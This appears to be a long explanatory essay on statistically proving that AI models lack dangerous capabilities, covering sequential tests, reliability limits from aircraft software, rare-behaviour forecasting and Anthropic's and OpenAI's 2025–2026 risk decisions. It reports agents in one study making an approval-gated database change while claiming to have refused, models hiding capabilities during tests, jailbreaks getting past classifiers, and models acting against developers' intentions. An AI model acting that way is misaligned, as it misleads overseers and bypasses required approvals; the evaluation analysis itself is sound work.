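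Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, lets testers examine results as they come in and often stop early. The testers compare two success rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, and keep a running score of how much better the lower one fits the results. Each failure adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009. Each success subtracts ln 10, or about 2.3, which cancels roughly 254 failures. If the testers accept a 5% risk of error in each direction, they stop and conclude that the capability is absent when the score reaches 2.94. They stop without clearing the model if the score falls to −2.94.

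With these settings, the test ends in favor of absence after 326 straight failures, and against it if two successes occur within the first 185 runs. Testing a model with a true rate of 0.1% takes about 400 runs on average, roughly a third fewer than the 628 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test uses up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is truly absent.

A 40% saving is useful, but testing for very low thresholds remains impractical. To tell a probability of one in a million from one in ten million with the same error rates, testers would still need more than three million clean runs.

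Evaluators also have to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose they restart the count after every success and stop once they have 299 failures in a row. A model with a 1% success rate has a 5% chance of passing from each fresh start, so it will pass eventually. A developer who patches a model after each success and then tests it again runs a similar risk if the patches do nothing.

### Testing for many capabilities

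A developer may test for 20 capabilities. If all of them were present exactly at their thresholds, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing its capability, the chance of at least one wrong clearance would be 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each test may be wrong only 0.25% of the time. This doubles the number of clean runs needed for each capability, from about (ln 20)/p₀ to (ln 400)/p₀, because 400 is 20 squared. At a threshold of 1%, the number rises from 299 to 597.

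Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from a method by the statistician R. J. Simes. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest, applies the full Bonferroni standard only to the strongest, and gradually relaxes the standard for the rest. This is less demanding than the Bonferroni correction, but its guarantee depends on how the results are related.

Whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. A developer who will release a model only if all 20 tests clear it does not need one. If the model has one of the capabilities, it will be released only if the test for that capability misses it, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. A developer who publishes 20 separate findings and expects readers to rely on each of them needs the correction. Neither approach accounts for success rates that add up, as in the earlier example of ten attack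 techniques that were each below the threshold.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The warning is sound for studies that start by assuming no harm, because a stricter standard makes danger harder to report. But if testers start by assuming that the capability is present, the correction errs on the side of caution, since they then need stronger evidence to report safety.

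### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists already use this kind of test to check temporal properties. In statistical model checking (Legay and Delahaye, *Statistical Model Checking*, 2010), a program simulates a system many times and checks whether each run satisfies a formula. It then uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the formula holds with at least a given probability. The test for absence is an example in which the formula is F d and the claim to establish is that its probability is below p₀.

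The analysts only need to run the system, so they can study systems with infinitely many states or internal workings that nobody can examine. This is a large advantage over exact methods. Gross and colleagues' analysis covered only a few tokens and left out the less probable branches, whereas sampling can follow a conversation to its end and draws from all the branches the model can take.

Sampling gives analysts an estimate that may be wrong. Legay and Delahaye point out that a highly accurate answer requires a very large number of simulations. No finite number of runs without d reduces the upper bound on the probability of d to zero, so sampling can never establish AG not-d for a system that actually branches at random.

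Each run also has to end, so a tester can observe whether d happens within 200 steps but not, in general, whether it would ever happen. If testers stop every run after an hour, they have tested only whether the model can do the task in an hour. McFadyen and colleagues' results with larger token budgets suggest that models can do considerably more in longer runs.

The time each run takes can be a problem even for small studies. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population and then gave one of its members a language model. Both versions needed only 20 simulations, which took about two seconds in the original and 8,917 seconds with the language model. At that speed, three million runs would take 42 years on the same machine.

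### The limits aircraft engineers found

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, for which a common requirement was fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a figure by testing. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10^-9, the average time to the first failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, when testing one copy of the system. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

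Fixing faults as they appeared did not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one program's record of bugs and failure rates to the required level, and estimated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take about 340,000 years.

They identified one favourable case, a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in testing. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. Language models partly fit this description, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a short answer takes seconds. Three million short answers may be affordable, but three million attempts at a long task would use 15 trillion tokens at McFadyen and colleagues' budget of five million tokens per attempt.

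Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees no failures for a period t₀, the chance of no failures for a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of going another t₀ without a failure is therefore 50%.

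Applied to runs instead of hours, this gives an even chance that, after 100 clean runs, at least one of the next 100 attempts succeeds. The 95% calculated earlier is higher because it assumes the worst rate the test has not excluded, whereas Littlewood and Strigini average over all possible rates. The choice of method makes little difference at the scale of a real deployment. After 1,000 clean runs, their formula gives only a 0.1% chance of no success in a million attempts.

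That is too pessimistic for a model as weak as GPT-2. But people's confidence in GPT-2 comes from what they already know about it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that an observer who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

They looked for other sources of such confidence and found each one limited. For example, if ten earlier products of the same method all met the standard, an observer with no prior opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting it. A developer who argues that earlier models in a series lacked a capability has even weaker evidence, because each new model is supposed to be better than the last.

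Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. They denied having set the fixed numerical limit that some readers had assumed, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so other doubts became more important, such as whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if a run has failed, can be trusted.

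In *No Task Fails Every Time*, for example, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents office tasks in a simulated company database and compared the database before and after each run. Models from one family made a change that required a review board's approval while saying they had refused to make it. Anyone grading the transcripts would have recorded safe refusals. If a grader misses half of all successes, the bound after n apparently clean runs is about 6/n instead of 3/n.

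Khurdi's results also show why testers need repeated runs. In 2,128 runs with nine models, no task led to damage every time. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but a single run of one of these caused no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 58% in a second group, but that is based on only five combinations. The most capable model caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on the task with the review board. At that rate, testers would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

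### What counts as one run

All these formulas assume independent runs, but safety tests often contain groups of similar prompts. Kaur shows how much this can reduce the evidence. If prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a related problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful would be more relevant. Kaur notes that the card does not give this figure.

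Skilled attackers adapt as they go, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial, not 100. A second trial has to start from the beginning, preferably with a different expert.

One such trial can still be very informative. Kaur gives an example in which an expert would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign favours "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence. But if the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would be very weak evidence.

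To estimate the 90%, the expert has to attack a model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Models with deliberately hidden abilities, such as the password-locked ones, could serve this purpose, and the results would make a failed elicitation much easier to interpret.

### Users who choose their prompts

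Legay and Delahaye give a "big warning" that statistical model checking does not work for systems that combine chance with choices that have no assigned probability. A deployed language model is such a system, since users choose the prompts.

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from a collection of a million, run each once and see no successes. The bound of 0.3% applies to the average over the collection, so 3,000 of the million prompts could still work every time. A user who knows one of those prompts will succeed at the first attempt, and the average would not reveal this. To show that none of the 1,000 chosen prompts works 1% of the time or more, testers would need about 299 clean runs for each, or 299,000 altogether, and the other 999,000 prompts would still be untested.

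Kaur makes the same point about any difference between test prompts and real ones. A clean test places no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the developer assumes something about how the two sets of prompts are related. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. In one of the two settings they analyse, the number of samples required depends on how much the environments in the family differ. To use such a result, a developer would first have to define the family, which is difficult when attackers can invent new prompts.

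### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

When a test never produces the behaviour, its result doesn't distinguish prompts that almost produced it from prompts that had no chance of doing so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference by estimating each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

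Their main experiments concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. Instead of sampling answers, the researchers usually calculated, token by token, the probability that the tested model gave to one particular harmful answer. The 3/n limit applies only to counts of successes and failures, so researchers using this method can measure a probability of one in a billion without sampling a billion answers.

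They then looked at how the highest probability that any single prompt elicits the behavior grows with the number of prompts. Under their model, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^-8 and the best of 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^-2 for the best of 10,000 and 10^-1 for the best of 100,000. Testers who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have seen the behavior, yet a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include one that elicits it about one time in ten.

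The researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a test set of 100 to 1,000 and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that used the whole set of prompts was too low in 72%. In a smaller study, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

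They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment is harmful, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

This forecast is more informative for a safety case than a clean record, but it is not a bound. The probability of one exact answer leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt, and they simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The method seems hard to apply to a task such as breaking into a network, which has no fixed text whose probability one could compute. A forecast that approaches the danger threshold is a good reason for concern, but a low forecast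 is weaker evidence of safety, because the most dangerous real prompts may not resemble any in the sample.

### Negligible and reliable success rates

Researchers who study repeated sampling usually report "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one task this is 1 − (1 − p)^k on average, the same formula as for an attacker who keeps trying. For a whole benchmark it is the average over tasks, so two models can score the same with one attempt but differently with more. Suppose one model solves each of two tasks a quarter of the time, and another solves one task half the time and never solves the other. Both score 25% with one attempt, but with ten attempts the first model scores 94% and the second 50%. Jones and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hughes and colleagues, which found that the share of a benchmark's prompts that get past a model's safeguards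 also grows predictably with the number of attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use success rates to define what a model can do. They treat a rate below about 2.3% as negligible, a threshold they get by applying the rule of three to 128 failed attempts. They call a rate of at least 12.5% reliable, because eight attempts then produce at least one success on average. Rates in between are "transitional".

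The study aimed to describe how training changes a model, and two thresholds do that better than one. In a safety case, however, the lower threshold would be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues associate it with "statistical impossibility", but an attacker with a 2.3% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Their explanation of how abilities emerge is more worrying for inability arguments. If a task has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task only 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts will usually produce no successes. If further training raises each step to 70%, the model completes the task 17% of the time. In their experiments on artificial algebra problems, models trained only on single steps learned to solve longer problems, and success on the steps predicted success on the whole problem well.

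Testers should therefore measure the steps as well as the complete task. Estimating a rate of 30% takes far fewer runs than estimating one of 0.24%, and a model that is good at every step may be one round of training away from the complete task. An attacker may not need that training. Someone who can check each step, and repeat it until it succeeds before going on, would need about 17 attempts at single steps on average, compared with about 400 at the whole task.

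### When more runs stop helping

A model that recognises tests and hides a capability would fail every run for the same reason, so its failures are not independent evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability and, if it does, a 10% chance that it would hide the capability in every test of a certain kind. Enough clean runs can rule out the case where the model has the capability and shows it openly, but not the case where the model hides it, because hiding it also produces clean runs. The developer's estimate that the model has the capability therefore falls from 50% to about 9% and no further, whether the testers do 10,000 runs or 10 million.

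A different kind of test, such as fine-tuning, can lower the estimate further. If fine-tuning would expose the capability in four out of five models where prompting does not reveal it, then finding no sign of it after fine-tuning would lower the estimate from 9% to about 2%. Once the estimate has reached 9%, a few well-chosen fine-tuning experiments are more useful than another million runs of the original test.

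## Anthropic's capability decisions of 2025 and 2026: acting when neither claim is proved

A developer whose tests leave a small chance that a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to release it. Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not found that Claude Opus 4 needed them.

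Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matched capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model before Claude Opus 4 had the baseline set, ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had also been better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons.

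One experiment shows why the question was hard to settle. Volunteers had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, while people with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70%, which was above the best estimate but within the margin of error. All the participants also made critical mistakes. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 42%, give or take 11 points, so the whole range was below the threshold.

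Anthropic had other evidence too, but its decisions followed the same pattern. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but wrote of Opus 4 that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in the Longterm Wiki).

### Three states of evidence, two rules

For a fixed budget and threshold, a model either has a capability or lacks it. But testers may have shown that the capability is present, shown that it is absent, or shown neither, as with Opus 4.

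A policy has to say what happens in each state, and there are two simple rules it could use.

| State of the evidence | "Add safeguards unless absence is shown" | "Add safeguards only if presence is shown" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| Absence shown | Baseline safeguards | Baseline safeguards |
| Neither shown | Stronger safeguards | Baseline safeguards |

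The rules disagree only in the last row, where the evidence is inconclusive and the burden of proof decides the outcome. The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly a developer will test. Under the second rule, a developer that runs few tests will rarely show that a capability is present, so it will rarely have to act. Under the first, the same developer has to pay for safeguards that better tests might have shown to be unnecessary.

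Anthropic used the first rule. It explained in its announcement that the higher standard applies to models that reach a threshold and to those it has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. It called the Opus 4 decision precautionary and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the safeguards look compulsory under its own summary of the policy, since it had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

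A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has "reached ASL-3" differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Both have the same safeguards on the day of release, but they differ in what Anthropic has claimed and what it may do later. Anthropic kept the option of removing Opus 4's protections if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. That option would make little sense if Anthropic had already found that the model was above it.

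The first rule is easy to follow when the stronger safeguards are ready and not very burdensome. Anthropic had started preparing them after it released Sonnet 3.7, because it expected the next models to be close to the threshold. The main new measure was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block material that would help with such weapons. They used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Without the stronger safeguards, the same rule would have required Anthropic to hold the model back, which would have given it a much stronger motive to conclude that the capability was absent.

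With the safeguards in place, Anthropic needed a claim about deployment paths rather than about the model's inability. It aimed to make "universal jailbreaks" rare. These are prompting methods that work on a whole range of dangerous questions, and Anthropic thought an amateur would need one because making a weapon takes months and many separate questions. Anthropic did not claim that the classifiers were unbeatable, because testers had already found a few ways around them.

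### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. In the system card released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability. It nevertheless chose to treat the model as High and switched on the safeguards for that level.

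The two companies described the same state of evidence differently. Anthropic said that it could not rule the capability out, and OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of it. Both statements were true of both models, though the first sounds alarming and the second reassuring. A reader has to look at what OpenAI did next, because a developer that intended to do nothing could have written the same sentence.

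A few weeks later OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. A developer can't enforce classifiers on a model that other people run on their own computers, so treating gpt-oss as High as a precaution would have left OpenAI little choice but to withhold the weights. Because this precaution had a greater downside, OpenAI needed stronger evidence, closer to a finding that the model lacked the capability. That may be why it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible.

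### From thresholds to degrees of risk

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a single report on all its models, including those it uses only internally. The first was the *Risk Report* (2026) for February, and the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6.

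The report's conclusions are ratings such as "very low" and "low", but the reasons for them include other kinds of claims. Anthropic doesn't put any of these claims in logical form, so the middle column below is an interpretation.

| Claim in the February report | Form | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields | Universal: no available way of using it achieves this | A staff survey |
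| The strongest models may be able to help novices make known weapons | Existential, and left open | Trials with volunteers, virology tests |
| Users are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known weapons | Probabilistic, over deployment paths | Classifiers and attempts to beat them |
| Opus 4.6 cannot give substantial help with new kinds of weapon | Universal | Trials with experts |
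| The risk in each category is "low" or "very low" | Probabilistic | All of the above, plus judgement |

The probability in the last row differs from a probability in PCTL, which describes how often a system with a known diagram would reach d. "Very low risk" also covers uncertainty about the diagram itself, including whether the model has the capability. Suppose one developer is certain that its model is capable, and thinks the safeguards leave a 0.05% chance of catastrophe a year. A second has no safeguards, thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is capable, and thinks a capable model would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. Both arrive at 0.05%, so the rating alone doesn't show which position a developer is in. More tests for the capability could change the second developer's figure a great deal, but they wouldn't help the first, who needs better safeguards.

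Anthropic also distinguishes the "marginal" risk that its own models add from the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A claim about marginal risk compares two trees, one with the company's models and one without. The marginal risk can be low even if d is likely in both trees. Anthropic rates both kinds of risk, so it can't rely on its competitors' carelessness to make its own risk look low.

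### A survey of 16 staff

The universal claim about research concerns AI that could do research and development by itself, especially on AI, and so make progress too fast for governments or companies to adapt. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate the activities needed for R&D" in key fields.

Anthropic's usual tests gave little support to the claim that Opus 4.6 was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it solved about 21 out of 45 on average. But it reached or nearly reached the highest possible score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems, so those tasks could no longer show that an ability was absent. On a second set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided in advance that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence.

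So Anthropic relied mainly on surveying its own staff, as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, points out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought this more likely than not. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

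METR objected, among other things, that the most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, would all have ticked it. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 didn't give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. In the summary of its original review, however, METR explains that one person had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

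Following up only the alarming answers is a problem even if everyone was honest. If five people misread the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other, and nobody asked them. The form was also leading. Its heading described it as a survey about ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and its question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Even if all 15 remaining answers were sound, they would be opinions about the model, and with so small a sample, as many as 18% of such staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

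METR's most important objection was to the claim rather than the survey. If an AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might speed up enormously even though people still chose the direction of research. The logic helps explain why the February argument did not cover this case. "Full automation" means that the model can do every task that research involves, so denying it requires only one task that the model cannot do. Anthropic could point to the vague week-long project as such a task. That is decent evidence against full automation, but it gives very little support to the claim that progress could not speed up dramatically without it.

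METR also wanted an argument for using AI research as an early warning for other fields. If models could automate weapons research before AI research, the warning would come too late. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that models would automate AI research first, but the report did not compare the fields.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed with the rating anyway, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any key field. This outside evidence covers only what people have managed to do with the model so far, which is a large and varied sample of paths but not all of them. But many companies would pay a great deal for this capability, so months of failure by the public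 to obtain it are more persuasive than 16 answers to a questionnaire.

The arrangement was not fully independent. METR saw confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. However, Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one long virology task, above Anthropic's 0.8 mark for ASL-3. But Anthropic had not repeated the experiment with volunteers, so its best evidence about real people still came from Opus 4. It admitted "significant uncertainty" about what the scores meant for someone working on a weapon for months, partly because experts disagree about how much of the skill needed comes only from practice.

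The "very low but not negligible" rating therefore depended on the safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers took part in an average month. A single success proves that a working jailbreak exists, and some hackers did succeed, so Anthropic could not claim that nobody can beat the classifiers. It claimed that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks were rare. It knew of none since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones it learned of privately.

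The words "publicly known" limit the attacker to jailbreaks that are already public. Someone who can only search the internet for a jailbreak is in the same position as Maisy, who could dial the safe's combination but did not know it. Anthropic dealt separately with attackers who discover a jailbreak themselves, buy one, steal the weights or misuse an exemption. It called most of these unlikely, without giving figures. A single life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions.

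The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered one group of conversations had gone without the classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. In August, the company changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

This was a mistake about which paths existed. The February argument depended on the classifiers covering every route to the strongest models apart from the listed exemptions, and a single unlisted route made that false. Better classifiers would not have helped, and neither would more bounty hunters, because they were attacking the classifiers and not looking for places where Anthropic had forgotten to run them. The company sent identical test prompts through its own service and those of two cloud providers to confirm that all of them blocked the same content, but such a check covers only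 the routes on its list.

For new kinds of weapon, which could be far deadlier than anything in the past, Anthropic returned to an inability argument in its February report. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not give substantial help even to a well-resourced team, and rated the risk "low" but "with substantial uncertainty". The automated tests gave little support to this judgment. On questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, the model scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It also passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks in a set, and the upper threshold on three of them.

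The reassuring evidence came from tests with people. In one trial, experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above Anthropic's minimum of 1.8 for ruling out the capability. But the average can be high even if one protocol is excellent, and one could be enough. Specialists who spent two days questioning the model found it a "useful force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research. They also said that it invented citations, was overconfident and did not consistently produce new ideas.

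Anthropic had also not yet worked out in detail what sort of help would matter most to such a team, so nobody could say which strategies an inability claim had to cover. It had removed some dangerous material from the model's training data, but acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore the lost ability by fine-tuning.

Anthropic handled the two categories differently. For known weapons, it had added safeguards because it was unsure whether the models had the capability. For new ones, it accepted substantial doubt and concluded that the models were below the threshold, partly because classifiers broad enough to block this kind of misuse would also block a lot of valuable biology. That may be the right decision, but it shifted the burden of proof for a reason unrelated to what the models can do.

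### What had changed by August

In August Anthropic published a second report, *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to mid-July. The company had revised two of its thresholds since the first report.

The threshold for automated research had been the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, another outside summary, Anthropic had made this more specific by April. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation sped up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers a possibility that, in METR's view, the February argument had missed.

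The two conditions have different logical forms. The claim that a model could replace the staff is about what it would do on paths that nobody has yet tried, whereas the claim that the pace of progress has doubled is about the path that events actually took. The second claim is therefore easier to investigate, but it still requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews Anthropic's evidence on both claims. To find out whether models could replace its researchers, Anthropic tested whether they could find the root causes of problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that were easy for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its strongest model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace the staff would score about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model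 2"* (2026) describes this strongest model, "Model 2", as an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. On the pace of progress, Anthropic's index of model capabilities was still rising. The Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic did not believe AI had caused the jump. It concluded that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in its rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

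METR reviewed this part of the report as well, this time with much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Neither side had proved its claim, so the evidence was again in the third state. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, a threshold that a model has plausibly crossed counts as crossed. Applying that rule here would have substantial consequences, because Anthropic's policy lists measures to complete by the time models reach this point, including ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development that other AI systems check for problems. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing them all.

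The threshold for new weapons changed too. In February, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a team of experts. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. This test is stricter, because many models that can significantly help a team could not replace an expert. A useful "force multiplier", as the specialists called Opus 4.6, might count as significant help but would not count as a substitute. Under the new definition, the same test results therefore make a stronger case that the capability is absent.

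One reasonable defence of the change is that "significantly help" is vague, and testers can more easily decide whether a model does an expert's job. Mowshowitz accepts substitution as the main scenario but worries about considering only that. He also expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the thresholds give outsiders only a rough idea of what a company will do.

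In September 2026 an outside group, MCNAIR, examined Anthropic's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was still below the threshold for new weapons. It noted that the finding depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as it knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this threshold in May. Trials with experts are probably better evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and new models now arrive every few weeks.

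For known weapons, the evidence had moved in the other direction. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of summaries, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" by April, and a Benzinga article on Webull reports that by August Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed it. Anthropic did not have to rush to develop safeguards, because it had introduced them a year earlier, when it was still unsure. This is the best practical argument for the precautionary rule, although the gap in the classifiers shows that a company can have safeguards without running them everywhere.

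The August report also covers models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic raised its rating for this from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Whether graded claims are more than opinions

Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates a rating of "very low" from "low" or "medium", so the conclusions are somewhat impressionistic. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case set a limit of one in ten million a year. A critic could at least try to show that a system exceeded that limit, but showing that a risk is not "low" is much harder.

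Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, makes a broader objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues against a proposal to require companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to stop development until they can. In his view, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects safety cases to rest on "unprincipled judgements" that tend to favour deployment, because companies will be under great pressure to continue, and dangerous development would then proceed "with a stamp of approval".

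He also raises a problem that better judgement would not solve. A company can do harm without deploying anything, for instance if somebody steals its research, and a rule that stops development only when a model looks dangerous may act too late. He compares this to braking only at the edge of a cliff.

Anthropic's reports give his argument about judgement some support. Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers to its survey, redefined a threshold in a way that made a capability's absence easier to show, and required less proof of absence where safeguards would have cost more. Each choice has an innocent explanation, and no clear rule prohibited any of them. METR's first review would probably not have stopped anything either. It appeared in May, months after Opus 4.6 came out, and METR agreed with the conclusion even though it found the evidence inadequate. An auditor with the power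 to halt development would have had to decide which of these two findings to act on.

But Westover's argument is about models capable enough to be dangerous. For a weak model, an inability argument can be convincing without much theory. His objection becomes more serious as inability arguments fail, and the saturated tests and the "likely crossed" threshold suggest that they are failing.

The best argument for graded claims starts from the fact that the alternative, a rule about the burden of proof, also depends on judgement. No test can completely rule out that someone could get dangerous help from Sonnet 4. When Anthropic "ruled out" the need for ASL-3 for that model, it must have meant that the remaining chance was too small to act on. Somebody had to decide how small was small enough, so the rule relies on an unstated probability threshold.

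Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion if the model has the capability. They are then worth buying if the probability that it has the capability is above 0.1%. Probabilities of 0.01% and 40% both fall under "neither shown", but only the second justifies the expense. If the precaution is instead to cancel the release, at a cost of $1 billion, the break-even probability rises to 10%. This would justify asking for less proof of absence when safeguards are expensive, as Anthropic did for new weapons, provided that the developer states the costs and the probability so that others can dispute them.

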